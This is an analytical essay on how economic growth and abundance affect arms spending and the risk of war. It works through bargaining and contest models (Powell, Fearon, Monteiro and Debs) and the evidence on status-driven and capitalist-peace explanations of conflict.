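The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, the highest it has recorded. After inflation, this was 41 percent more than in 2016. Spending also rose from 2.2 to 2.5 percent of world gross domestic product (GDP), the highest share since 2009. Most of the extra spending therefore came from economic growth, and the rest from countries devoting more of their income to arms.

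China comes closest to the m/(1 + m) result. Its military spending grew by 62 percent between 2016 and 2025 but was 1.7 percent of GDP in both years. Over the same period, spending grew by 11 percent in the United States while its share of GDP fell from 3.4 to 3.1 percent, and it grew by 39 percent in India while its share fell from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. In all three countries, economic growth paid for the increase without the military taking a larger share of GDP.

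When military spending changed a lot as a share of GDP, the cause was usually a change in threat. Germany's share rose from 1.1 to 2.3 percent and Poland's from 1.9 to 4.5, as Russia's war in Ukraine frightened its neighbours and Europeans began to doubt American protection. Ukraine spent 40 percent of its GDP on its military. A graph in Conversable Economist's *Snapshots of Global Defense Spending* (2026) shows that world spending fell in the early 1990s. The world had not suddenly become rich, but the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed a rival.

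The contest model can produce shares this low if most output is secure. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's version, two equal rivals who can seize only 5 percent of each other's output each spend 2.5 percent of their resources on arms, provided war destroys secure and contested goods at the same rate. That share would not fall as they grew richer. If the world economy grew a thousandfold and military spending stayed at 2.5 percent, the world would spend 25 times its present output on its armed forces each year. Governments also set military spending targets as shares of output. In 2025 the members of NATO, the Western military alliance, agreed to spend 5 percent of GDP on defence and security by 2035, so the target in dollars will rise as their economies grow.

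### What would shrink arms budgets

Growing wealth would reduce the share of income spent on arms if the thing in dispute did not grow in value with the economy. In the simplest model in Garfinkel and Skaperdas, two rivals compete for a fixed prize, and each spends m/4 of the prize's value, where m measures how strongly arms spending affects the odds of winning. If m is 1 and the prize is worth 100, each spends 25, which is a quarter of an income of 100 but only 2.5 percent of an income of 1,000. The share might fall this way in a dispute over a barren island, but probably not in one over a port or a chip factory, since these become more valuable as the economy grows.

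Otherwise, the returns to force would have to fall. That could happen if m fell, or if states could protect more of what they own. Drexler hopes cheap defences would allow this, and distance might do the same for star systems. Wealth alone may not reduce the returns to force. Force was far more decisive in the much richer world of the 1940s than in the seventeenth century, by Hwang's two estimates of m.

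A change in the returns to force could also make abundance harmful. The formula used so far depends on the ratio of the two sides' arms, so 20 tanks against 10 gives the same advantage as 2,000 against 1,000. In another common formula, only the difference counts, so a lead of 1,000 tanks gives a bigger advantage than a lead of 10. Hwang reports that Hirshleifer thought the ratio suited open battlefields with full information, and the difference suited wars in which the loser can find refuge and the winner tires.

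In the guns-and-butter model, suppose that a lead of 100 units of arms gives a 73 percent chance of winning, however many arms both sides have. Two rivals with up to 100 units of resources each then don't arm at all, because the butter they could win isn't worth the resources needed to get ahead. With 200 units each, they spend half on arms, and with 1,000 each, they spend 90 percent. Each side spends every unit beyond the first 100 on arms, so growth past that point doesn't give either side more to consume.

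## Growth that shifts the balance of power

When one rival grows faster than the other, the side that is falling behind may prefer to start a preventive war while its chances are still good. The cause is a commitment problem, since nobody can hold the rising side to a promise not to use its future strength. Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be before war becomes unavoidable.

### What a rising state can promise

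In Powell's model, two states share a benefit that arrives every year, such as the income from a disputed region. They can agree on how to split this year's income, but they cannot commit to future splits. Either can go to war at any time. The winner then takes all the income permanently, but the war destroys a fixed fraction of it.

Suppose the income is 100 a year, and both states count each year's income as worth 95 percent as much as the previous year's. All the income, present and future, is then worth 100 / (1 − 0.95) = 2,000. If war destroys 20 percent, the winner gets 1,600. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth 1,120 to it on average and 480 to the weaker state.

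Now suppose both expect the weaker state's chance of winning to rise from 30 to 60 percent within a year. Both would do better with a permanent 70–30 split, worth 1,400 and 600, than by fighting now. But next year the rising state could expect 0.6 × 1,600 = 960 from fighting, so from then on it will not settle for less, whatever it promises today. That leaves its rival at most 1,040 next year, which is worth 988 now. Even if the rising state also gives up all of this year's income, its best credible offer is 1,088. Its rival expects 1,120 from fighting now, so it attacks, even though neither state has misjudged the other.

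If the rising state's chance went up only to 50 percent, its best credible offer would be 1,240, and the two could keep the peace.

The general condition follows from the same steps. Let B be the value of all the income, and let δ be the weight that the states give to next year compared with this year (0.95 in the example). M1 and M2 are what the rising and the declining state can lock in by fighting now, and M1′ is what the rising state can lock in next year. The declining state fights if

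M2 > this year's income + δ(B − M1′).

B equals this year's income plus δB, so the right-hand side is B − δM1′. Rearranging gives

δM1′ − M1 > B − (M1 + M2).

The left side measures how far power shifts in one year. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party has received as much as it could get by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus, as in the example, where the shift is 912 − 480 = 432 and the surplus is 2,000 − 1,600 = 400.

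### How large a shift brings war

The condition becomes very simple for patient states, which care almost as much about next year as about this year. If D is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the income that war destroys, war follows when

D(1 − d) > d.

By waiting, the declining state loses a share D of whatever a war would leave, and by fighting it helps to destroy d.

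| Fraction that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning above which war follows |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point |
| 10% | 11 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| One third | 50 points |
| Half | 100 points, so no shift is large enough |

Less patient states tolerate slightly larger shifts in power. With the 0.95 weight used above, the threshold for a war that destroys 20 percent is 28 points instead of 25.

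The condition does not depend on total income. If income were a thousand times larger, the shift of 432 and the surplus of 400 would both be a thousand times larger, and the declining state would still attack. In this model, the level of abundance affects the risk of war only if it changes how destructive war is, while the effect of growth depends on how uneven it is.

Abundance could make war destroy a larger or smaller share of wealth. If rich societies are fragile and a war would ruin more than half of what they have, no shift in power could make a preventive war worthwhile. If a war instead always destroys 400, the shift needed to make it worthwhile falls from 25 percentage points when total wealth is 2,000 to 0.02 points when it is 2 million.

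These thresholds are the most favourable to peace, because they assume that the rising state hands over everything it credibly can. In Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, the rising state makes every offer, so in later years the declining state gets only what it could win by fighting. Its only compensation for losing power is this year's income. In the example, the declining state then attacks even if it expects its chance of winning to fall only from 70 to 67 percent.

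Powell let income vary from year to year and found that buying off a rival fails more easily when current income is small compared with future income. He had bad harvests and recessions in mind, but the prospect of enormous growth creates the same imbalance. If income in the example were about to rise a thousandfold, a declining state whose chance of winning fell by three thousandths of a percentage point would lose more than its rival could give it today. Powell mentions borrowing and foreign aid as ways out. A rising state could in principle borrow against its future, but nobody could lend it enough if the whole world were about to become a thousand times richer.

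Concessions can also shift power if the thing in dispute makes its holder stronger. Fearon found that such disputes end peacefully if each small concession shifts power only slightly. The stronger side gains a little at a time, and no single concession is worth a war. Sudden jumps in power are dangerous, as when a state gives up a mountain pass on which its defence depends. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, the same threshold as in the table.

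### When peace wastes growth

Powell's main model takes the total to be divided as given. In Monteiro and Debs's model, the total depends on how much a state invests, and this gives a weaker state a reason to start a war.

Their model has a dominant state and a weaker challenger. The challenger invests and produces output, and the dominant state then uses its hold over trade and supplies to claim part of it. The challenger can keep only about as much as it could win by fighting, so it invests less than it would if it could keep everything. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The dominant state might like to promise to take less, because then there would be more to share, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once the challenger had invested.

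Suppose the challenger's output is 20 times the square root of its investment. If it could keep everything, it would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. With a 30 percent chance of winning a war, it keeps only 30 percent of each extra unit it produces, so it invests 9 and produces 60, for a net gain of 51 that the two states share. Under peace, they therefore lose 49 of the possible gain. The winner of a war would avoid this loss because it could invest without fear of losing the proceeds.

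In the two-period version of the model, peace holds only if the waste in the second period is no larger than the cost of fighting in both periods. If fighting costs the two states a combined 30 per period, or 60 in all, peace can survive a waste of 49. If a new technology doubles what each investment yields, full investment would bring a net gain of 400 but peace brings only 204, so the waste rises to 196. The two states together now expect more from war than from peace, so no offer from the dominant state can satisfy both. Peace would have held if the cost of war had also quadrupled, to 240.

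In this model, unlike Powell's, a larger potential total can cause a war by itself if the cost of war does not rise to match. The larger total also makes weak challengers more dangerous than strong ones. With the better technology, a challenger with a 30 percent chance of winning invests less than a tenth of the ideal amount, while one with a 70 percent chance invests about half. The waste is 196 with the weaker challenger and 36 with the stronger one. A rising state may therefore attack before it has finished rising, whereas in the standard account it would wait.

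Monteiro and Debs also consider a longer contest in which the challenger's income adds to its military strength. The dominant state can then protect its position by seizing resources that the challenger would have spent on growing stronger. If both states are patient, the challenger can keep investing fully only if the yearly gain from full investment, multiplied by the shift in power a seizure would cause, is no larger than the yearly cost of war. Suppose a seizure would lower the challenger's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and war costs 30 a year. Full investment can last if it yields 100 a year, because the product is 5, but not if it yields 1,000, because the product is 50.

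In their account, the problem is milder when trade institutions make it costly to single out one country for punishment, or when the challenger has its own sphere of influence to supply it. Both give the challenger more secure access to resources without necessarily raising the total.

### Germany and Japan in 1941

Monteiro and Debs apply the model to the Second World War. In 1929 Germany's economy was 31 percent the size of the American economy, and Japan's was 15 percent. By 1938 Germany had reached 43 percent, and by 1940 Japan had reached 23 percent. Both were still far weaker but catching up, so by the usual logic of preventive war they should have waited. Instead Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and Germany declared war on the United States four days later, although its alliance with Japan did not oblige it to.

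Japan depended on imports and had spent decades conquering territory, including Taiwan and Manchuria, to secure them. In July 1941 it moved into Southeast Asia, largely for oil, and the American embargo followed. Monteiro and Debs argue that Japan then had to choose between a war it would probably lose and a peace in which the United States could restrict its growth.

Germany depended on American money. Between 1921 and 1931 it received 27 billion marks in private American loans, more than the 19.1 billion it owed in reparations over the same period. American lending dried up after 1928, and by early 1933 a third of German workers were unemployed. The Nazis blamed the crisis on Germany's dependence on the world economy. In a book he wrote in 1928, Hitler argued that without resources on the American scale Germany would sink to the rank of Holland or Denmark, and he set out to seize those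 resources in Eastern Europe.

Monteiro and Debs's argument fits Japan better than Germany, and it is incomplete even for Japan. The United States cut off Japan's oil in response to its conquests, and Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In April 1939 President Roosevelt offered Germany talks on freer trade if it renounced attacks on a list of more than thirty countries, and Hitler refused. Monteiro and Debs answer that nothing could have bound the United States to keep such a bargain. That is true, but a leader who mainly wanted access to trade would have had reason to test the offer. They also measure the rise of both countries from 1929, just before the Depression shrank the American economy, so some of that rise reflects American weakness. They do not claim that economic motives alone caused the war.

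Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, give an explanation of the Japanese attack that is closer to Powell's. As a country industrialises, it needs more imported raw materials each year, which a dominant naval power can cut off with a blockade. The country's economy may grow quickly while its prospects in a war get worse, which gives it a reason to strike early even though it looks like the rising side. They apply the same reasoning to Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and to its rivalry with Britain before 1914. Because such wars are too rare for statistical tests, Bonfatti and O'Rourke rely on historical narrative, and they present import dependence as one cause among many.

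Monteiro and Debs argue that since 1945 nuclear weapons have made war more destructive and trade institutions have made it more costly to cut off a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union each controlled large markets and supplies and traded little with each other, so neither could do much to hold back the other's growth. Monteiro and Debs expected economic ties between the United States and China to favour peace as long as trade rules made it costly to restrict China's access to markets and supplies. They wrote this before the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips.

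### How often power shifts that fast

Growth has to be extremely uneven to reach Powell's threshold in a year. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined output. If they start out equal, one economy must grow 57 percent relative to the other in a year to shift that chance by 11 points, and triple relative to it to shift the chance by 25 points. Monteiro and Debs call large, rapid shifts from economic growth "exceedingly rare". Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and West Germany, whose economies gained on the American one in the 1980s. The change was gradual, neither country built a powerful military, and the United States never treated either as a security threat. If AI let one of two equal economies double in a year while the other stood still, the shift would be 17 points, which is outside this historical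 experience.

Powell himself admitted that the size of the required shift may make the theory look suspect, partly because a state that is falling behind can spend more of its income on arms. In the contest described earlier, a side with 60 units of resources put as much into arms as a side with 140 and had the same chance of winning, so uneven growth on that scale would not shift military power.

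Keeping up is expensive, though, and Powell showed that a state able to deter its rival indefinitely may still prefer to fight so that it can stop paying to arm against it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or lead to some kind of dictatorship. If two equal states split an income evenly and a war would destroy 10 percent of it, each expects to get 45 percent of the original income by fighting. Each would therefore prefer war once deterrence took more than a tenth of its share. The world's military spending is far below that, at 2.5 percent of output.

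Krainin (2015) showed that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, which may come only after a delay. If one of two equal states grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 2 percent, the odds of winning a war move by less than 2 points in the first year, but after 18 years the faster state has 80 percent of their combined output. If war destroys 10 percent of the disputed income, that prospect is enough to make very patient states, which discount the future by 1.4 percent a year or less, fight now. If the disputed income also grows by 5 percent a year, states that discount by up to 6 percent would fight too, because growth makes the distant future worth more. China outgrew the United States by a wide margin for three decades without a war, but it started from a much lower base, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than 10 percent.

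The historical record is a poor measure of how often the danger arises, because a state acts on the shift it expects. If it attacks in time, the shift never happens and so cannot be counted. The main difficulty for quantitative tests is measuring what leaders expected, which *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* tries to do. The strongest statistical support Powell could cite came from American state governments, where parties that expected to lose power were more likely to adopt rules that made their policies hard to undo. He thought this evidence had limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they are between states.

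### Shifts that states choose

Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons. Such shifts are avoidable, because a state can decide not to build. A nuclear programme, for example, takes years to produce a weapon. If a stronger rival can see the programme, it can attack before the weapon is ready, and a state that foresees the attack will not start the programme. When military investments are perfectly visible, neither a shift nor a war occurs.

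War therefore requires uncertainty about what a state is building. If programmes can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to build in secret and present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion, even if there is no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear programme that did not exist. A reply in the exchange that followed Kocher's article quoted the political scientist David Lake, who objected that members of the American government were "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. If he is right, the cause was a mistaken belief rather than uncertainty. Reliable inspections could have helped in either case, provided that the government was willing to believe them.

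Kocher found the argument reassuring about China. It had acquired nuclear weapons in 1964, so that shift in power could not happen again. Building a navy able to project power around the world would visibly take decades, which would give the United States time to deter it. But if an economy could build a fleet in months, a rival would have little time to notice and respond, so very fast growth could make a chosen shift in power as dangerous as a hidden one.

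A declining state can also respond to a rising state with limited containment instead of war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does this when it does not know whether the rising state's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment gives a hostile rising state less reason to fake friendliness, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, that evidence is enough to avert a preventive war even when the shift in power is large, unless the declining state already knows that their goals are incompatible.

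Monteiro and Debs caution that containment that restricts a rising state's access to resources could provoke the war it was meant to avoid. The risk depends largely on how much growth the restrictions prevent compared with the cost of fighting. In their model, a policy that is safe at one level of technology can become dangerous at the next, because the same restrictions then prevent far more growth.

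## Rivalry over rank and relative gains

A state that expects to become weaker relative to a rival has reason to worry about the rival's growth, even while its own people are getting richer. But fear of attack is only one reason to care about rank, and abundance affects the other reasons differently.

A state's relative position can also affect what it gets later. In Fearon's (2018) model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, arms affect both deterrence and how two states settle a whole set of disputed issues, so a state that falls behind can expect worse terms on matters such as borders and trade. Leaders also guard their reputations because reputation can affect later disputes. *Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) describes statistical evidence that states are more likely to resist a threat when they will probably face the same challenger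 again.

People can also want rank for its own sake, because they enjoy honour or like to dominate others. Hobbes's "glory" is a motive of this kind. A rival's gain hurts people with this motive even if it doesn't endanger them or cost them money.

Good defences should calm a state that fears attack, and abundance should calm one that wants a larger share, provided that extra resources lose value as it gets richer. Neither calms a ruler who wants to be first. Dafoe and colleagues think it "largely futile" to argue about whether leaders want status as a means or as an end, because the motives are entangled. For example, a leader who flies into a rage at every insult may deter rivals better than a calm one. They are right that observers can seldom separate the motives behind a single decision, but the distinction matters for forecasting a much richer world, because only some of these motives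 would fade there.

### What growth cannot multiply

The positional goods that Fred Hirsch described are scarce for different reasons. Nature limits some, such as quiet beaches, which stop being quiet once everyone can afford to visit. Others, like the top job in a company, are scarce by definition. Hirsch compared the competition for positional goods to a crowd at a parade. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but if everyone does it, nobody sees better and they are all less comfortable.

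The clearest positional good among states is being the strongest. Growth lets both rivals spend more on competing for that position, but only one can hold it. This is why richer rivals spent a larger fraction of their wealth in the prestige contests that Schroyen and Treich modelled.

Drexler thinks that abundance would somewhat soften rivalry over status, because everyone could have a high standard of living despite large gaps in wealth. That would make coming second more bearable, but it would also reduce the fear of fighting for first place and losing.

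An example shows how strong this effect can be. Two rivals can split a total T evenly or fight, and the winner of a fight gets 90 percent of it. Each has a risk-aversion index of 2, so holdings of c give utility −1/c. Suppose that finishing ahead also adds 0.1 to a side's utility and finishing behind subtracts 0.1, however rich the two are. When T is 2, moving from half to 90 percent adds 0.44 to material utility, and rank adds a small amount more. When T is 2,000, the material gain is 0.0004, so almost all of the gain from winning comes from rank. The table shows how confident of winning a side must be before it refuses an even split.

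| What the loser keeps | Rank worth nothing, T = 2 | Rank worth nothing, T = 2,000 | Rank worth 0.1, T = 2 | Rank worth 0.1, T = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed 0.1 | 95% | 99.996% | 94% | 99% |
| 5% of T | 95% | 95% | 94% | 52% |

Rank makes little difference if defeat is ruinous however rich the world gets. But if the loser stays comfortable, abundance makes war much more tempting, because it removes the material reasons to avoid a gamble but not the pleasure of winning. If agents value rank less, this happens later, but the confidence of winning they need to choose war still falls towards 50 percent as T grows.

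### Minding what the rival gets

The bargaining model can include concern for position by having each side value its own share of the prize minus k times its rival's share. A side ignores its rival's share if k is 0 and cares only about the gap between the two shares if k is 1.

As before, the whole prize counts as 1, the first side wins a war with probability p, and war costs the two sides cA and cB. A peaceful split that gives the first side x is worth x − k(1 − x) to it. War is worth (p − cA) − k(1 − p − cB), because the rival's losses now count in its favour. The first side prefers peace if

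x ≥ p − (cA − k·cB)/(1 + k),

and its rival prefers peace if

x ≤ p + (cB − k·cA)/(1 + k).

The bargaining range lies between these limits, so its width is

(cA + cB)(1 − k)/(1 + k).

If war costs each side 0.1 of the value in dispute, and k is the weight each gives to its rival's loss relative to its own gain, the range of settlements both prefer to war is 0.2 wide when k is 0, about 0.07 when k is 0.5, and zero when k is 1. Concern for position therefore narrows the room for peace, but removes it only when a rival's loss counts as much as one's own gain. A narrow range is still dangerous, because a smaller error in judging the chances of victory can leave no settlement that both sides accept. The two sides can together overrate their chances by up to 20 percentage points when k is 0, but by less than 7 when k is 0.5.

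A deal is still possible when only one side cares about relative gains. If the first side has a k of 1 and its rival a k of 0, the range is 0.1 wide. A deal is also possible if each side minds the rival's share of the prize but takes no satisfaction in the damage that war does to the rival. The width is then (cA + cB)/(1 + k), which is still 0.1 when both have a k of 1. The range vanishes only if leaders count the other side's dead soldiers and ruined factories as gains. A leader who fears invasion might do so, since a damaged rival is less dangerous, but a leader who wants glory might not.

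As in the simpler model, abundance changes this range only if it changes the costs of war relative to the prize.

An old experiment gives a hint about how large k might be. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game*, a 2026 essay, revisits work that Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and their colleagues published around 1960. In one of their games, two players each earned 4 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 3 and the other earned 1. Each player earned more by cooperating, whatever the other did. Yet at least one player defected in 72 percent of plays. Defecting against a cooperating partner reduced the defector's earnings by 1 and the partner's by 3.

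By the formula above, a player whose k is more than one third would defect in this game whatever the other player did. Two rivals with a k of one third have half the bargaining range of rivals who ignore each other. Minas and his colleagues thought players were trying to maximise their lead over their partners, and they saw similar behaviour in other games. But players who tossed a coin would have produced at least one defection in 75 percent of plays, so the 72 percent could also come from confusion. The essay concedes that early laboratories did not routinely check whether participants understood the payoffs.

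The essay also models players who dislike being behind but get no pleasure from being ahead. If their dislike is strong enough, they cooperate when they expect others to cooperate and defect otherwise. Reassurance that others will cooperate can therefore change their behaviour, but it could not change the behaviour of a player who wants to be ahead.

### When a rival's gains are dangerous

In the 1980s and 1990s, political scientists argued about whether states care more about absolute gains (how much they get) or relative gains (how much they get compared with others). Joseph Grieco defended the realist view that states often fail to cooperate because they fear others will gain more. His opponents thought states cared mostly about their own gains and could cooperate more easily.

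Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that neorealists and neoliberals had both built their conclusions into their assumptions about what states want. He linked concern for relative gains to the constraints states face. A state that wants only wealth will still worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival could profitably use it to attack.

Suppose that two states have 100 units each, and a trade deal would raise one to 110 and the other to 130. If they fight, the war destroys 5 percent of their total resources and the winner takes the rest. Force is decisive enough that the odds of winning are the square of the ratio of resources (m = 2 in the contest model). After the deal, the richer state would win 58 percent of the time, so it could expect 133 from attacking, more than the 130 it would have in peace. The poorer state could expect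 only 95 from the war, less than the 100 it has without the deal. Unless it could later negotiate a settlement to avoid the war, it would do better to refuse the deal, even though it cares only about its own wealth.

If war destroys 10 percent, an attack is worth only 126, so the smaller gainer can safely accept its 110. The threshold is about 7 percent, and it would be the same if both states were a thousand times richer. This reason to worry about relative gains therefore disappears when war is destructive enough, but not when states merely become richer. Later, Powell (1996) found that the probability of war depends on the gap between the existing division of benefits and the distribution of power. When the two match, a state would gain too little from fighting to make up for its losses.

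*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's blog post, accepts Powell's argument that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. It adds that any good worth fighting over has to be divided, so a better deal for one side is always a worse deal for the other. In 1993 China and India reaffirmed a border that China had largely imposed after their 1962 war, and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The post treats such goodwill as a dividend, separate from the division itself. This is a fair point about borders, but Drexler's case for abundance rests on the dividend, and a large enough one could make a disappointing border worth accepting. The post's objection to optimism about repeated cooperation is stronger. The usual models assume both players survive to the next round, but a state that can eliminate its rival may do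 so instead of waiting for the dividends.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more states. Suppose a state values its own gain minus half of the average gain of all other states, and a partner offers a deal worth 10 to the state and 30 to the partner. If there are only two states, the deal is worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the state refuses. If there are five, the other four gain 7.5 on average, so the deal is worth 10 − 3.75 = 6.25 and the state accepts. It would also have to consider that another state might take the deal if it refused.

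Grieco objected that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument instead of answering it, and that Powell's model, though useful, left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result about the number of states did not depend on the disputed assumptions, according to the abstract of their exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). Even if Snidal was right, his result is less reassuring when two states are far ahead of the rest, because he accepted that relative gains could still shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

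### Have states fought for standing?

In *The Past and Future of War*, the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow tried to count how often states have gone to war over rank. He examined 94 wars between 1648 and 2008 that killed more than 1,000 people and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He used historians' accounts and some original documents to judge who started each war and why. He lists 107 motives in all, because some of those who started wars had more than one.

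| Motive | Number of wars | Share of the 107 motives |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (rank among states) | 62 | 58% |
| Security | 19 | 18% |
| Revenge | 11 | 10% |
| Material interest | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 7 | 7% |

Lebow's *Why Nations Fight* lists standing as a motive in 66 percent of the wars, including those in which it was only a secondary motive. It was a motive in 11 of 16 wars in the eighteenth century, 21 of 24 in the nineteenth and 17 of 31 in the twentieth. Standing remained a leading motive throughout this period, even though the world economy grew enormously. Wars for material interest, by contrast, became rarer once leaders stopped believing that the world's wealth was fixed.

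Lebow says he favoured other motives over standing wherever he could. He counted any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime as a war for security. Even so, the totals depend heavily on one scholar's judgement, and he had a theory to support. He put Hitler's attacks on Western Europe, the Balkans and Russia under "other" because he thinks they have no rational explanation, whereas Monteiro and Debs explain the German war partly by the search for resources. He concedes that security looks unimportant partly because he recorded only the motives of those who started wars. The states they attacked were usually fighting for their safety. He also gives two different totals for the number of initiators, 107 and 120.

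The larger weakness is that he studied only wars. Rivals may care about rank just as much in peacetime, so the motive could appear in most wars without doing much to cause them.

The historical evidence is also ambiguous, because leaders who talk about prestige may mean the deference that keeps their country safe. On 24 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia failed to protect Serbia, it would be considered "a decadent State" and its prestige in the Balkans would collapse. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia's leaders saw the crisis mainly as a matter of status. Jack Levy disagrees in a discussion of Renshon's book (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues 2019, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*). He thinks the Russians feared losing influence and seeing the balance of power turn against them. Sazonov's report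 to the tsar on 25 July said little about status and a great deal about preventing Austrian domination of the Balkans.

Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2017) avoids some of Lebow's problems because it compares states that started conflicts with states that did not. It measures a country's status by the diplomats it receives, giving more weight to those from high-status countries. An algorithm sorts countries into groups whose members exchange many diplomats. A state has a status deficit if it ranks higher in its group for material power than for status. Renshon found that states with larger deficits were more likely to start military disputes and wars. Starting a conflict also raised a state's status, and winning it added only a little more.

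This suggests another way growth can lead to conflict. If a state's economy and army climb the rankings faster than other governments grant it recognition, its status deficit widens even though nobody has taken anything from it. But Robert Trager, one of the reviewers, pointed out that this makes it hard to separate a wish for status from the effects of rising power, which could cause wars for the reasons Powell gave.

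The reviewers also found that the status deficit had no effect on conflict before the First World War, although historians think leaders cared most about status then. Among major powers, it seemed to have no effect on who started military disputes. The measure of status also ranks Bavaria as the leading state of 1817 and England as only the fifth. Renshon agreed that the algorithm puts some states in the wrong groups and that the link between deficits and war is stronger for small states. The evidence is therefore weakest for the great powers, whose wars do the most damage.

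Renshon also ran experiments in which people could keep putting money into a project that never made a return. Participants put in more if he had prompted them to think about threats to their status, and this held for political and military leaders too. The effect was weaker among participants who felt powerful. If states behave in the same way, the most dangerous ones may be proud states with little power, but an investment game is very different from a decision to go to war.

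Dafoe and colleagues report that research in the 1970s on gaps between deserved and actual status gave inconsistent results. They also warn that studies of crises can understate how much status and reputation motivate leaders, because leaders who care about their reputation avoid quarrels in which they might have to back down. The cases in which backing down would do the most damage therefore rarely happen.

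### Many hierarchies and peaceful prestige

Rank is scarce within any one hierarchy, but there can be many hierarchies, so ten states can each come first at something. Renshon found that states compare themselves mostly with a small group of peers, and Dafoe and colleagues note that an actor with a low rank may leave a hierarchy and build a new one where it ranks higher. Norway, for instance, has sought standing through humanitarian work instead of military power. States in a richer world could afford more of these pursuits.

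Having several hierarchies helps only if rank in each one settles a different question. A ruler who wants to be obeyed will not be satisfied with first place in science or sport. According to Dafoe and colleagues, conflict can also arise when it is unclear who ranks above whom, for example because actors rank differently on several dimensions. If one state has the larger economy and another the larger army, each may expect the other to give way.

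Some kinds of status are also less exclusive than first place. Being a great power is more like belonging to a club, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that in a large group one more member takes only a little from the others. Lebow finds that the established powers generally admitted successful newcomers, as they did with Russia and Prussia in the 1700s and later with Germany, the United States and Japan. But most of these newcomers had first proved themselves by winning wars, usually against weak or declining states, so admission kept the peace among the strong at the expense of those states.

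States can also buy prestige without fighting, and have spent vast sums on national airlines and space exploration with little hope of profit. Renshon found that membership of international organisations went with higher status, particularly between 1961 and 2001. But seeking prestige can bring a state close to war, as it did Germany before the First World War. Germany had no interest in acquiring Morocco, but it threatened force over the country in 1905 and 1911 because its leaders wanted Britain and France to treat Germany as a world power. It also built a fleet to rival Britain's. In 1911 and 1912 it gave up that costly race and moved resources back to its army, and relations with Britain improved for a time. Levy sees Germany in this period as a great power that was unwilling to fight for status. Germany still went to war with Britain in 1914, for reasons that historians dispute.

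Whether states pursue status peacefully depends partly on whether war still earns respect. Lebow argues that since 1945 a successful attack no longer raises a state's standing and may lower it, as he thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq did for the United States. He attributes this to changing ideas, not greater wealth. Renshon finds instead that starting a conflict raises a state's status, but he measures status by counting embassies, and governments may send more diplomats to an aggressive country because they are worried about it.

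## Wealth, resources and wars between states

Some scholars give wealth much more credit for peace than Lebow does. The rich democracies have not fought a war with each other since 1945, even though they include old enemies such as France and Germany. But most are also allies of the United States, and a few have nuclear weapons, so their record does not show that wealth kept the peace.

### Do richer states fight each other less?

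In 2007, the political scientist Erik Gartzke made the best-known statistical case for a "capitalist peace". It challenged the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. He studied militarised disputes, in which one government threatens, displays or uses force against another, between pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992. Once he accounted for economic development, openness to foreign capital and the similarity of the two countries' foreign-policy interests, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference.

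Gartzke's reasoning fits the bargaining model. A country whose economy relies on skilled work and capital has little to gain from seizing land. Open financial markets help rivals judge each other, because threats drive investors away. A leader who keeps making threats despite the losses is probably serious. Countries with similar interests also have less to quarrel about.

Only the first of these effects comes from wealth itself, and Gartzke found that this effect depended on distance. Development made disputes less likely between neighbours but more likely between countries far apart, since rich states can afford to send forces across the world. He has also argued that rich countries compete less for resources and clash more over other governments' policies and leaders. If he is right, a much richer world might have fewer border wars and more interventions.

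Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, criticized Gartzke's result on democracy. Gartzke's analysis left out observations from before 1966 and those involving certain communist countries. It controlled for region, which can absorb real differences between peaceful and violent regions. It also mishandled the effect of time, which matters because two countries that have been at peace for decades are likely to stay at peace. Dafoe concluded that these choices produced the result and that the democratic peace remained one of the most robust findings in the field. Even if Dafoe is right about democracy, wealth could still have an effect of its own.

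A different test measures how much more common a third factor would have to be among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to fully explain why democracies fight each other less. According to *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, it would have to be 47 times as common. Financial openness is strong enough to explain the difference only for militarised disputes in the 1980s, and only with Gartzke's own measure of democracy. Figures on financial openness are missing for the whole of the 1950s, so this explanation cannot be tested for that decade.

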